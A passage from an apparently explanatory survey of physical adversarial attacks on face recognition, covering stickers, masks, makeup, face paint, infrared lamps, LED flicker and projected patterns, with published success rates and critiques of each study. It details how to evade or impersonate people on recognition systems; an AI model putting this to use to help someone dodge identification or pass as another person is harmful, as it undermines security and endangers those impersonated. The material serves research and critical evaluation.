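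Researchers mostly responded to the newer models by using larger areas or different parts of the face. In *On adversarial patches* (2019), Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues attacked an ArcFace model with printed patches. According to Shen and colleagues, Pautov's team tried patches where eyeglasses sit, on the forehead and on the nose, and found that position made a large difference.

### Stickers on hats and foreheads

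Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, put a rectangular, colour-printed paper sticker on the front of a hat to stop ArcFace from recognising the wearer. They simulated how the paper bends around the head so that the pattern would still work when worn. A hat can change a recognition score by itself, so they isolated the pattern's effect by comparing pictures of the person in the same hat with and without the sticker.

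*Face De-Identification* describes the hat sticker as keeping a natural appearance, but reports no observer ratings to support this. Hats often carry logos, so a printed panel on one is familiar, but this panel might not pass for a logo.

Zheng and colleagues moved the sticker to the forehead. Their method, PadvFace, adds models of several things that the hat study had left out, including the colour errors of the printer and camera and the wearer's facial expressions. It also changes the order in which the search meets these conditions. Expectation over transformations, the method described earlier, gives every condition equal weight from the start. PadvFace begins with the easy ones, giving condition $i$ the weight

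$$p_i = 1 - \frac{L_i}{\lambda},$$

where $L_i$ is the current loss under that condition, so a high value means that the attack is failing there. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. A condition with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a loss of 0.4 gets 0.2. When $\lambda$ rises to 1, the weights become 0.9 and 0.6, so the harder condition counts for much more. The search therefore finds a pattern that works somewhere before it tries to make one that works everywhere.

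Ten people tested the stickers, each sitting half a metre from a camera that moved along a rail. The rail gave every sticker the same small changes of angle, 5 degrees to either side and 2 degrees up or down. The tests covered three light levels and four expressions and produced 5,880 pictures, compared with 128 in the hat study. Zheng and colleagues reported similarity scores instead of success rates because a success rate depends on the threshold. They also re-tested the hat-sticker method on the same ten people, under normal light and with a neutral expression.

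The next table adds a threshold of 0.35 to those results, which is the value that *City Sentinel* uses with its ArcFace embeddings.

| | No sticker | AdvHat | PadvFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity with the wearer's own record | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Wearers who fall below 0.35 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average similarity with the target's record | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Wearers who rise above 0.35 with the target | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

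The counts use each wearer's average score, so results for single frames could differ. At the stricter threshold of 0.72 that *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* uses, all ten wearers would evade recognition with either sticker and none would impersonate anyone. Stickers can fairly reliably stop an ArcFace model from recognizing the wearer in a laboratory, but they are poor at making it match the wearer to a chosen person.

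Little effort went into making the forehead sticker look ordinary. It is a printed rectangle, 13 centimetres wide and nearly 6 high, that covers most of the forehead. Zheng and colleagues said they had left inconspicuousness to future work because results were far from satisfactory even without that constraint. The sticker therefore improved on the eyeglasses partly because it did not have to be inconspicuous, which had been the appeal of glasses.

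FaceAdv, a method by Shen and colleagues, spreads its adversarial pattern over three small stickers, on places such as the brow and the bridge of the nose. Its generator and discriminator learn only the outline of the stickers, such as a circle or a hexagon. Shen and colleagues argued that varied shapes would make people nearby less vigilant, but they didn't report having anyone rate the stickers. Their own comparison of methods lists visibility to human eyes as FaceAdv's limitation.

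Larger stickers made impersonation more successful. In tests on image files, Shen and colleagues lengthened the sides of each square sticker by a quarter, which increased its area by 56%. Successful impersonation rose from 16.9% to 56.7% against ArcFace, from 58.0% to 89.3% against CosFace and from 89.8% to 99.8% against FaceNet. Choosing the smaller stickers therefore greatly reduces an attacker's chance of success against ArcFace, but only slightly against FaceNet.

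The physical comparison with the glasses is similarly complicated because the glasses had to resemble real designs, while only a smoothness term restricted the stickers' printed colours. Some of the stickers' advantage may come from that freedom, and some from their positions on the face.

### Everyday stickers, bandages and fabric masks

*Face De-Identification* describes Adversarial Sticker, which leaves the design of real decorative stickers unchanged and searches for the position and rotation at which they confuse the model. Because the pattern isn't computed, it looks like an ordinary sticker. A cartoon on an adult's cheek might still draw attention, though less at a festival than at a bank. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, cite success rates of 76.3% against FaceNet and 72.9% against SphereFace,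 another recognition model, on a standard set of photographs.

*Face De-Identification* describes an attack that prints a computed pattern on a medical bandage and adjusts its size and placement, for both dodging and impersonation. The bandage supposedly arouses no suspicion because it gives the wearer a reason to have something on her face. A plain beige bandage would not look suspicious, but one with a computed pattern might.

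Fabric masks cover far more of the face and became a normal sight during the Covid-19 pandemic. Adversarial Mask, the best-known example, prints the same pattern on the cloth for every wearer. Kaznacheev and colleagues report that it lowered the average similarity score under ArcFace by 0.554 on photographs of celebrities and reduced re-identification on security cameras to 3.34%. A plain mask also hides the nose and mouth, and their summary does not give its score, so these figures don't show how much of the effect came from the pattern.

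Later designs were meant to improve the mask's appearance. One method searches visual styles for a mask that lets the wearer pass for a chosen person, and it was tested in image files, in the physical world and on commercial services. Other designs replace cloth with a printed three-dimensional covering. *Face De-Identification* concludes that even methods meant to be inconspicuous, including the original fabric mask and the bandage, rely largely on qualitative argument instead of measurement. How ordinary a mask looks also changes over time. In 2021 a patterned mask could attract less attention in a shop than a bare face, but today it may attract more.

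Realism can also help an attack transfer to models that the attacker hasn't seen. *Face De-Identification* describes a method that uses a face-generating network to restrict a patch to patterns resembling natural facial features. An unrestricted pattern can exploit quirks of the substitute model that the real target doesn't share, whereas features that look like part of a face are more likely to influence every face recognition model. The survey reports that such restrictions have improved both realism and transfer, the same gains that the learned glasses showed.

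Most measurements of physical attacks come from laboratories. Wang and colleagues cite 26 studies in which researchers photographed people under laboratory conditions and passed the pictures to a model or an online service, but only four that tested complete systems such as phone unlocking.

### A patch made without access to the model

In 2025, Kaznacheev and colleagues introduced another forehead attack, GaP (Gaussian Patch), which requires no knowledge of a model's internals. The software starts with a blank grey rectangle, adds soft-edged blobs at random, queries an ArcFace model for the new similarity score each time, and keeps the blob that lowers the score most. After 10,000 to 20,000 queries, it produces a symmetrical grey pattern meant to work for any wearer.

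The researchers compared it with two simple alternatives, drawing all three onto photographs. The figures are the share of picture pairs whose similarity fell below the match threshold.

| On the forehead | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Patch of another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

Against ArcFace, the attack's success depends almost entirely on the computed pattern. But an image of part of a stranger's forehead is enough to defeat FaceNet in two thirds of cases, and skin looks much more ordinary on a forehead than grey blobs do. Nobody in this study wore such a patch, so the result only suggests that an attacker facing a weaker model might not need a strange pattern.

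The study also supports the idea that restricting a search can improve its results. When the researchers allowed colour, the success rate fell from 80.7% to 70.1% against ArcFace and from 86.4% to 58.2% against FaceNet. Every grey pattern is also a possible colour pattern, so the best colour pattern must be at least as good as the best grey one. The search must therefore have been worse at finding patterns that worked on new photographs. The patch also became less effective when the researchers dropped the symmetry requirement, which they had imposed partly to make it look more natural.

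Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera, once indoors and once in daylight. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%, depending on the light and the set of other faces in the database. The patch worked at least as well in daylight as indoors. These rates are high for a single pattern worn by ten people, but the published results include no run with a bare forehead or a plain patch. Given FaceNet's results with the forehead graft, much of its error may come from covering that part of the face.

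The paper says the method preserves "wearable aesthetics" and notes that people wear sensors and decorations on the forehead. But it also lists the patch's visual conspicuousness as a limitation and says that human observers would probably detect it in many security settings. Both statements are the researchers' judgement, since they did not ask any observers.

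## Makeup and face paint

Airport staff often ask travellers to take off hats and glasses before a camera checks their faces. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) cites this as a drawback of adversarial accessories. Makeup mostly avoids the problem, since staff are unlikely to make anyone remove it. Some people try to mislead face recognition by painting bold shapes on their faces and accept being noticed, while others use eye shadow, blush and contouring that would pass for everyday makeup.

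### CV Dazzle

Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle in 2010 as his master's thesis at New York University. He named it after the dazzle painting of First World War ships, whose bold shapes left a ship visible but made its size and heading hard to judge. In *CV Dazzle*, Harvey describes a similar aim of keeping faces visible to people while software fails to find them. The designs, which he calls looks, combined makeup with hair styled across the face. He presented them as fashion, so a look that drew stares had not failed.

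The early looks targeted the Viola-Jones face detector, which Sharif and colleagues later attacked with wigs and hats. The detector has 20 to 25 stages of tests, which mostly compare the brightness of neighbouring areas. To find out which features it responded to, Harvey generated the pictures that it rated most face-like, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best. These pictures had dark areas around the eyes, a steady nose bridge, darkness under the nose and strong symmetry.

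A face avoids detection if it fails any one stage of the detector, but failing a stage takes a large change in brightness. Suppose the eye sockets have a brightness of 80, the cheeks have 140, and a test requires the cheeks to be brighter. A faint tint that lightens the sockets by 10 and darkens the cheeks by 10 leaves a gap of 40, so the face still passes. The paint has to close the gap of 60, a change anyone can see. Changing colour without changing brightness doesn't help, because the detector works on a greyscale image. Harvey therefore advised dark makeup on light skin and light makeup on dark skin.

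DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines* warned that ordinary eye shadow and eyeliner make a face easier to detect, because they darken an area whose darkness helps the detector find a face. To evade this detector, a wearer therefore had to depart from normal makeup.

Harvey tested photographs of five looks on three front-view versions of the detector and one side-view version. All five defeated the front-view versions, and four also defeated the side-view one. The pose and lighting were similar to those of a passport picture, and he cautions that other lighting would move the shadows and change the results.

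The first five looks stopped being useful as security systems replaced Viola-Jones with neural networks, which Harvey estimates happened between 2013 and 2016. He has advised against using them since 2016. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie, 2016) tested ways of evading Facebook's detector and found that modern detectors could often locate a face even when clothing covered part of it. Harvey designed two new looks for use against neural networks in 2020, but he gives detection results only for the first five.

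*Novel AI Camera Camouflage* (2024) repeats the criticism that CV Dazzle is theatrical and doesn't work on modern detectors. Its own makeup is subtler, but the paper offers little evidence that it works on modern detectors, because the tests relied mainly on detectors of the Viola-Jones type.

### Keeping makeup within ordinary limits

Makeup meant to go unnoticed has to fool the software within much tighter limits. A designer can restrict the changes to places where people wear cosmetics, such as the eyelids, cheeks and lips, and to colours they wear there. She can also penalise any design that doesn't resemble photographs of real makeup, as the discriminator did for the learned glasses.

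Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Adv-Makeup*, restricted their changes to eye shadow. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a generator and a discriminator produce the eye shadow, and a blending step adjusts it to the face, because makeup learned from one person's photograph can look pasted on when applied to someone else. To help the attack transfer to other recognition models, the software trains against several and favours changes that also work on a model it didn't train on.

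Yin and colleagues report much better black-box results than earlier attacks, including against commercial systems. They call the attack imperceptible, but the eye shadow is plainly visible and is meant to look ordinary. According to Guetta and colleagues, the physical version used a tattoo-like patch of eye shadow stuck around a person's eye instead of ordinary makeup. They consider the patch conspicuous, though they were promoting a rival method and report no observer ratings for either method.

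### Natural makeup in a corridor

Guetta and colleagues had a makeup artist apply the cosmetics by hand. They worked out each person's makeup on a photograph, using FaceNet as a substitute for the ArcFace model they meant to fool. The first step was to find the parts of the face that mattered most to FaceNet, with the function

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \|f(a) - f(n)\|^2 - \|f(a) - f(p)\|^2 + 0.8\big).$$

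Here $f$ gives the embedding, $a$ is the photograph that will receive the makeup, $p$ is another photograph of the same person and $n$ is a photograph of a randomly chosen stranger. If the squared distance from $a$ is 1.5 to $n$ and 0.3 to $p$, $L$ is 2.0. If makeup changes those distances to 1.1 and 0.9, $L$ falls to 1.0. The software calculates how strongly each pixel affects $L$ and marks the most influential regions on a heatmap.

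The researchers then used a virtual makeup program to add makeup to the most important region and tested the picture again. They repeated this until FaceNet no longer recognised the person, and stopped there to keep the makeup light. They allowed only conventional techniques, such as contouring, blush, lipstick and reshaped eyebrows. They drew no shapes and avoided colours such as blue, green and white.

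An attacker who relies on transfer usually has reason to use more makeup than is needed to fool the substitute model. Here the minimum was enough, at least in image files, where ArcFace also failed to recognise any of the 20 participants.

Ten men and ten women aged 20 to 28 took part in the physical test. Each walked down a corridor past two cameras three times, once with no makeup, once with random natural-looking makeup and once with the adversarial makeup. The random makeup was about as intense as the adversarial makeup or more intense, by a measure of colourfulness. The table gives the share of video frames in which ArcFace recognised the participant, out of those in which the detector found a face.

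| | No makeup | Random makeup | Adversarial makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

The random makeup makes this a better-controlled test than most studies of accessories. Random makeup lowered recognition by about 14 percentage points, and applying makeup in the computed places lowered it by a further 33. The effect of random makeup varied widely between people. It cut recognition of one woman from 34.74% to 4.39% but hardly affected one man, who went from 66.2% to 65.0%. Adversarial makeup reduced recognition to 0% for the woman and 2.41% for the man.

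The system raised an alarm only after recognising someone in seven frames. At ten frames per second, a ten-second walk produces about 100 frames, and 1.22% of those is roughly one.

The conditions favoured the attacker, however. Distance, angle and lighting caused ArcFace to miss the participants in more than half of the frames even when they wore no makeup, so the makeup only had to prevent matches in the rest. The match threshold was also fairly strict. The system required a cosine distance below 0.42, or a similarity above 0.58, whereas *City Sentinel* accepts a similarity of 0.35. With a lower similarity threshold, the system would have matched more of the frames.

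The researchers base their claim that the makeup looked natural on limits they set themselves. They call it highly inconspicuous but didn't ask anyone who saw the participants whether they agreed, and a colourfulness score doesn't measure whether a guard would find contouring odd on a particular face.

### Stripes and chevrons

*Adversarial Camouflage* again uses bold paint, but to defeat recognition instead of detection. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg looked for a single pattern that would work on any face and people could paint themselves. They chose stripes and chevrons because a few numbers for width, angle and colour describe the whole pattern. The software overlays a pattern on many photographs at 40% opacity, measures how closely each face still matches its owner, and adjusts the numbers to lower the match.

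The team ran this search with and without a restriction on colour, and the restriction made the attack less effective. For chevrons designed and tested on the same ResNet-50 model, recognition accuracy was 84.5% with the restriction and 64.4% without it. The difference was smaller for stripes, with accuracies of 88.6% and 83.3%.

Each of these figures is for the best pattern found in ten searches, but the searches did not find the strongest possible pattern. Unrestricted chevrons designed on a different model, TransFace, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 53.0%, further than the chevrons designed on ResNet-50 itself did. The 20-point gap is therefore only a rough measure of how much the restriction weakens the attack.

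It also doesn't measure how much effectiveness an attack loses by being inconspicuous, because the researchers justify their limits by real-world applicability. They set a minimum stripe width because painting many fine stripes would be impractical, and they kept colours close to a reference list, allowing for slight variation in photographs. They mention inconspicuousness only later, as a requirement in military uses that restricted patterns might suit, and the Luxembourg Army funded the research. Chevrons across the face would stand out on a city street in any colour.

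Before painting anyone, the team had the image generator in ChatGPT add the patterns realistically to 92 photographs. They painted three patterns on 20 people: a random one, chevrons with unrestricted colours and stripes with restricted colours. They photographed each person with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances, and took extra pictures of those who normally wear glasses, for a total of 1,120 photographs. The next table shows accuracy averaged over ten recognition models.

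| Pattern | Generated pictures | Painted faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Chevrons, free colours | 26.2% | 80.2% |
| Stripes, restricted colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |

The patterns ranked in the same order in the simulation as on real faces, but their effect on real faces was much smaller, especially for the chevrons. Part of the difference comes from the photographs. The generated pictures started from a public collection of varied images, while the team photographed the painted participants at high quality in consistent light, and took all of each person's pictures on the same day. The paint lowered the similarity scores, but often not below the match threshold. About a quarter of the chevrons' effect on real faces also appeared with the random pattern, so some of it comes from wearing any paint.

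Results differed sharply between models. Three of the ten were transformers, a type of neural network that directly relates distant parts of an image. The chevrons reduced their accuracy to between 44% and 50% in the generated pictures, but it stayed between 91% and 94% on painted faces. Two versions of FaceNet, an older type of network, fell to 49% and 55% on painted faces. Network type doesn't fully explain the difference, because two ResNet models, also of the older type, still reached 95% and 97%.

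Several participants reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore an adversarial pattern. The researchers suggest that Apple sets a strict threshold to keep strangers out, which would make dodging easier. These reports are anecdotal, and failing to unlock one's own phone is much easier than escaping a search with a looser threshold.

Light makeup cut recognition to 1.22% while bold chevrons left it at 80.2%, but these results don't show that subtle makeup is more effective, because the test conditions differed. Guetta and colleagues designed makeup for each person and tested it on video in which the system already performed poorly. The Luxembourg team used one pattern for everyone and tested it on clear photographs that the models matched almost perfectly without paint.

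The Luxembourg researchers concede that covering the face is usually a simpler and more effective way to stay anonymous. Harvey prefers makeup because some cities ban masks.

### Natural-looking faces in image files

Most recent work on realistic adversarial faces uses diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. The attacker adds noise to her photograph and has the diffusion model rebuild it, using a recognition model to steer the result towards the target's embedding. The rebuilt picture can look like an ordinary photograph and still match the target.

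Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) report that *Adv-TGD*, which edits the face without being limited to cosmetics, has an average impersonation success rate of 85.90% against four recognition models. This is about 3 points higher than an earlier diffusion method that produces makeup. Their second method, *DiffAttack* (2026), alters the whole image, including the background, and reaches 84.86%. *Flux-Guard*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), combines an attack with edits that users request in words, to protect pictures they want to post online. Wang, Wang and colleagues note that some adversarial makeup styles are so striking that they draw attention even in a photograph.

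These results apply to digital images. The software may slightly change the shape of a nose, the texture of the skin or the shading under a cheekbone, and no cosmetic can reproduce such changes exactly. Nobody has to apply the result to a moving face or photograph it under a ceiling light. *Adv-TGD* and *DiffAttack* report image-quality scores that compare images with other images, so a good score doesn't mean that a painted face would look normal in person. The work does show that many natural-looking images can fool a recognition model. A makeup artist might be able to reproduce some of them, but someone would have to apply the makeup to find out.

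### Makeup on real skin

A person can't apply makeup as precisely as software draws it. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Real-World Adversarial Examples involving Makeup Application*, allowed for this by blurring the edges of the makeup during the search, so that the attack couldn't depend on exact boundaries. They tested full-face makeup with photographs of eight colleagues and complete access to the model. In one demonstration, the model didn't recognise the attacker wearing the makeup in any of the video frames.

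Their other headline figures, 84% and 96%, shouldn't count as success rates, because it is unclear what they measure. In the text they are the accuracy of the attack, but in a picture caption they are the share of frames in which the model correctly recognised the attacker.

Simple shapes tolerate errors better. When the Luxembourg team slightly varied the colour, width and angle of their patterns in image files, accuracy usually changed by less than 1 percentage point and never by more than 4.3 points. Three painters needed five to ten minutes per face and became quicker with practice. The makeup in the corridor study required a professional, and an attacker working alone at a mirror might do worse.

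Sweat and wear add errors that blurring doesn't account for. Smudging softens edges, but makeup that fades or runs also loses contrast with the skin, which weakens the attack. An attacker could apply more to compensate, but would then look heavily made up at the start of the day. Neither the corridor study nor the Luxembourg study reports results after hours of wear or on sweating faces, so their figures apply best to fresh makeup.

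Skin tone affects both the strength of makeup and how it looks. A brown that adds a strong shadow to pale skin may barely show on dark skin, so a pattern with fixed colours doesn't change every face in the same way. Designing for each wearer avoids this, but software trained on photographs of makeup also depends on whose faces are in the photographs. Ahmadieh and Karimian criticise makeup-based methods because their datasets introduce demographic bias and suit some users poorly. Guetta and colleagues describe two early makeup datasets that contain only white women.

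Makeup also draws more attention on some people than on others. The adversarial makeup worked almost as well on the ten men in the corridor as on the ten women. But its techniques and colours were limited to those of everyday makeup, which women wear far more often than men in many places. Lipstick and eye shadow that nobody would notice on a woman at an airport might draw a guard's attention on a man. A male attacker could use only light contouring and eyebrow makeup, but he would then have fewer ways to change how his face looks on camera.

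## Visible light, infrared and projected patterns

Accessories and makeup look much the same to a camera as to people nearby, but light can look different to each. Digital cameras respond to some infrared light that people can't see, and many record flicker too fast for the eye. An attacker can use either difference to change the recorded face while the scene looks normal to bystanders. Everyone can see a pattern from an ordinary projector, but it disappears when the attacker switches the projector off, leaving nothing for a guard to examine.

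### Infrared light on the face

A colour camera has separate sensor elements for red, green and blue light, but all three kinds also respond to near-infrared light, which has slightly longer wavelengths than red light. Where near-infrared light falls on a face, the camera may record a light purple patch while people see bare skin.

According to Wang and colleagues, Yamada and colleagues pioneered this approach by fitting a visor with near-infrared lamps, which worked mainly against older recognition methods. The lamps shone directly at the camera. Bystanders could see the visor but not the light.

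Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Mask*, mounted infrared lamps under the peak of a cap and pointed them at the wearer's face. They call the attack "totally unobservable by nearby people" because the light is invisible and only the tiny, nearly transparent lenses show, but they did not test this with observers. Someone watching the camera feed might well notice purple spots on the face. As a defence, Zhou and colleagues suggest using software to look for the spots, which their own calibration tool already detects.

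For dodging, they shone enough infrared on the face to stop the software from finding its landmarks. One experimenter wore the cap in front of a camera for five seconds, turning his head as far as he could. The software found no face in any frame, which they report as a 100% success rate. They give no result for the same movements with the lamps off, although turning the head far to one side can by itself stop software from finding landmarks.

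Impersonation needs finer control, so the software treats each infrared spot as a soft-edged circle and searches for the positions, sizes and brightnesses that bring the wearer's embedding closest to the target's. The search adjusts only 21 numbers for five spots, whereas a search for an eyeglass pattern can adjust thousands of pixels separately. Zhou and colleagues say that this restriction lowers the success rate but makes the attack more tolerant of errors.

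They attacked FaceNet with full knowledge of the model. Two faces counted as a match when the squared distance between their embeddings was below 1.242. The experimenter tried to pass for four people whose embeddings were already between 1.242 and 1.4 from his, so they were close to matching before he switched on any lamps. He had up to ten minutes per target to adjust the cap while a computer showed him the changing distance, and he succeeded with all four.

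The paper's headline figure for impersonation, over 70%, is the share of targets for whom the software could calculate a working set of spots. It does not come from tests with anyone wearing the cap, and it covers only the targets most similar to the attacker. The table averages the results for three attackers.

| Distance between attacker and target before the attack | Targets with a working set of spots |
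|---|---|
| 1.242 to 1.4 | 75% |
| 1.4 to 1.55 | 47% |
| 1.55 to 1.7 | 18% |

Zhou and colleagues did not try targets at distances above 1.7. They recommend that a group of attackers send whichever member looks most like the target.

The attack also needs a camera that lets infrared in. Many cameras have a filter that blocks it, and Wang and colleagues say the spread of these filters has made infrared attacks less practical. Zhou and colleagues thought in 2018 that filtering was not a feasible defence, because surveillance cameras need infrared to film at night. They also tested the phones and laptops around them, including an iPhone 6s, and all of them registered infrared. Both groups could be right if the filters in cheap cameras weaken infrared without removing it, since light from strong lamps close to the skin could still show up in the image. An attacker can rarely tell from the outside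 how much infrared a camera admits.

Sunlight also contains infrared, so spots that stand out indoors fade outdoors. Zhou and colleagues suggest more powerful lamps for bright places, but estimated that their own already put about 2,100 watts per square metre on the skin, 50% more than sunlight. Because of the possible medical risk, they did not recruit a large group of volunteers, and the experimenter cooled down for five minutes after each minute of exposure. Someone trying to cross an airport unrecognised would have to wear the lamps for much longer than a minute.

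*Face De-Identification* describes a later attack called Agile that shines an invisible infrared laser into the camera's sensor. The attack requires nothing visible on the attacker's face, but someone has to keep the laser aimed at the lens.

### Recognition systems that use infrared

Some recognition systems light the face with their own near-infrared lamps, so they work in the dark and are less sensitive to room lighting. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) cites Apple's Face ID and Microsoft's Windows Hello as examples. There was some reason to expect these systems to be harder to fool, because infrared pictures vary less than colour pictures and have one brightness value per pixel instead of three.

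An infrared camera can distinguish an accessory's visible colours only if they reflect different amounts of infrared, so red and green patches that reflect the same amount look identical to it. Cohen and Sharif therefore designed eyeglass frames in shades of grey, with the same kinds of smoothness and printability terms as the 2016 glasses. On a scale from 0 to 255, their printer could reproduce only shades between 40 and 180 for the infrared camera, so the search had to avoid darker and lighter ones.

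Bystanders would see frames with a mottled grey texture, which is probably less striking than the multicoloured patterns of 2016. Cohen and Sharif wanted the frames to be inconspicuous but report no observer ratings. They also tested face masks digitally and judged them conspicuous, because the attack drew odd facial features on the cloth. Any accessory is harder to see in a dark room, where the system works just as well.

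Three people wore the frames in a dark room, and the researchers took ten photographs for each attack on each of six models. The models matched each infrared photograph to the most similar person in a gallery of ordinary photographs. Dodging succeeded in 98.33% of photographs and impersonation of randomly chosen targets in 77.77%. One of the six models had undergone adversarial training, in which developers add attacked pictures to the training data. This training reduced the success rate of impersonation to 36.66% but left that of dodging at 96.66%.

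Dodging was easier here than it would be in many real systems because the models had no match threshold. A wearer dodged recognition whenever anyone else in the gallery scored higher. Before the attack, the models correctly identified between 91% and nearly 100% of infrared test pictures. The test set included the three wearers in eyeglass frames, which suggests that plain frames were not the main cause of the successful dodging, although Cohen and Sharif don't report the wearers' results separately.

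The researchers had full access to the models. They also tested frames on models other than the one the frames were designed for. Dodging succeeded in 23% to 63% of photographs when the two models were closely related, but in at most 13% for all but one pairing when one model had a different design. An attacker who doesn't know which model a door uses could easily fail, even with frames that worked every time in her own tests.

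### Glasses sold as infrared protection

Some companies sell glasses that they claim block infrared face recognition. Wang and colleagues describe goggles based on a similar idea, which use materials that absorb or reflect light instead of lamps. The goggles disrupted the software before it reached the recognition step.

A coating that reflects or absorbs near-infrared light could plausibly hide the eyes from a camera that works only in that band. The camera would record the lenses as bright or dark patches, while someone across a table would see fairly ordinary glasses. But the lenses have to let visible light through for the wearer to see, so an ordinary colour camera still records the eyes and the coating gives little protection from it. A maker's claim of protection could therefore be true for a phone that uses infrared without applying to a shop's colour security camera.

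A demonstration in which a phone refuses to unlock is also weak evidence, because the phone may have rejected the picture when it couldn't detect the eyes, without comparing the face with a stored record. A convincing independent test would compare coated and uncoated lenses on the same people with several kinds of camera, and report how much the coating lowered the similarity scores. Cohen and Sharif's high dodging rates don't support the makers' claims, because those rates were measured with opaque printed frames whose patterns were computed against known models.

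### Flicker that only the camera records

*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) explains that phone and web cameras commonly have a rolling shutter, which exposes one line of pixels at a time. If a lamp switches on and off during this process, the camera records some lines with the lamp on and others with it off, so the picture has stripes. People in the room see steady light if the flicker is fast enough.

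Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, put the limit of human perception at 200 flickers a second. They calculate how bright line $i$ of the picture will be as

$$r(i) = k \int_{t_i}^{t_i + t_e} l(t)\, dt,$$

where $l(t)$ is the brightness of the lamp at time $t$, $t_i$ is the moment when the line's exposure starts, $t_e$ is how long the exposure lasts, and $k$ depends on the camera. Each pixel in the line has its normal value multiplied by $r(i)$.

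Because of the integral, a long exposure washes the stripes out. Suppose the lamp is lit for half of every cycle. If the exposure lasts a quarter of a cycle, some lines receive light throughout and others receive none. If it lasts ten and a half cycles, every line receives light for between five and five and a half cycles, so the brightest lines are only 10% brighter than the darkest.

Fang and colleagues used wide dark bands to break up the eyes, nose and mouth so that the detector would find no face. They used narrow bands to leave the face detectable but add false contours that change its embedding. A stronger perturbation is easier to see here too, because wider bands require the lamp to stay dark for longer, and people notice the flicker if it stays dark too long.

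In the tests, a phone photographed three volunteers from 18 to 28 centimetres away. In normal light, three face detectors found every face in the main test. Under the flickering lamp, two of them found none at any distance. The third missed up to 97.67% of faces at 18 centimetres and 92.67% at 28.

These distances are typical of someone unlocking a phone, but most door and surveillance cameras are further away. The width of the bands depends on the camera's timing, so when a person steps back, her face covers fewer lines but the bands stay equally wide. A pattern that crossed her eyes, nose and mouth may then cross only one of them. Other lamps and daylight also brighten the dark lines.

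The phone's exposure time of 1/4000 of a second was very short for an indoor photograph. Fang and colleagues say that an attacker can adapt to other exposures by adjusting the flicker, but the equation suggests a limit. With an exposure of 1/50 of a second, a line comes out completely dark only if the lamp stays off for the whole exposure. A lamp that is on and off for equal times could then flicker at most 25 times a second, which people would see. Fainter stripes might still defeat some detectors, but these tests don't show that.

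Fang and colleagues also report a 100% success rate for an attack they call dodging, but they use the word differently. They photographed the attacker and a legitimate user under the flickering lamp and counted a success when the system matched the two faces. To get through a real door this way, the attacker would need to control the lighting both when the legitimate user enrolled and when she arrived herself. The stripes give the two faces a shared feature unrelated to identity, and the result doesn't show what would happen if the stored photograph had no stripes.

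*State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023) reproduces a scene as a person would see it, with nothing unusual, next to the camera's picture, which is full of black stripes. A guard watching the feed would notice the stripes immediately but might take them for a fault, since some ordinary LED lamps also cause stripes on camera. This gives the attacker some plausible deniability.

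A camera with a global shutter exposes every line at the same moment, so flicker may make a whole frame lighter or darker but can't produce stripes. This attack therefore depends on the camera having a rolling shutter, which a buyer can avoid.

### Patterns projected on the face

*Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses a webcam and a commercially available projector. The software photographs the attacker, computes a pattern that moves her embedding towards the target's, adjusts the pattern for the projector's position and colours, and projects it onto her face.

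They tested the method on 50 people in a room with fixed lighting. The software had full access to FaceNet and SphereFace. They used patterns computed on FaceNet against a commercial system whose internals they didn't know. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating the actor Rowan Atkinson (25 people) | 92% | 84% | 60% |
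| Impersonating one of three other celebrities (15 people) | 93% | 80% | not tested |
| Impersonating the five most similar people in a database (10 people) | 88% | 78% | not tested |
| Dodging (10 people) | 100% | 100% | 70% |

Passing for one chosen man on an unknown commercial system in 15 of 25 attempts is a strong result compared with most accessories. But each attempt lasted about 30 seconds and counted as successful if any single picture scored above the threshold, so a low success rate per picture can become a high one per attempt. If a camera took 150 pictures and each had an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one would pass in 78% of attempts. This way of counting is fair if one match opens a door and the system allows 30 seconds of trying, but it would be a poor measure of dodging, because a surveillance system may need only a few good frames to identify someone. Nguyen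 and colleagues don't state a separate rule for dodging, and they did not project random patterns for comparison.

The attacker doesn't have to keep completely still. The participants moved their heads naturally, and the patterns were designed to tolerate shifts, rotations and changes of size. But a projector doesn't move with the face as lamps on a cap do, so the attacker has to stay in the beam and at a distance where the pattern is in focus. Nguyen and colleagues list poor focus and extreme poses among the causes of failure. The method suits someone standing at a door or sitting at a laptop, but not someone walking through a station.

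Some attempts also failed in strong ambient light. A projector can only add light, so its pattern loses contrast as the surroundings get brighter. If the room light gives the skin a brightness of 100 and the projector adds 50 in some places, those places are 50% brighter than the rest. If daylight gives the skin a brightness of 1,000, the same projector makes them only 5% brighter. Turning up the projector restores the contrast for the camera, but also for bystanders.

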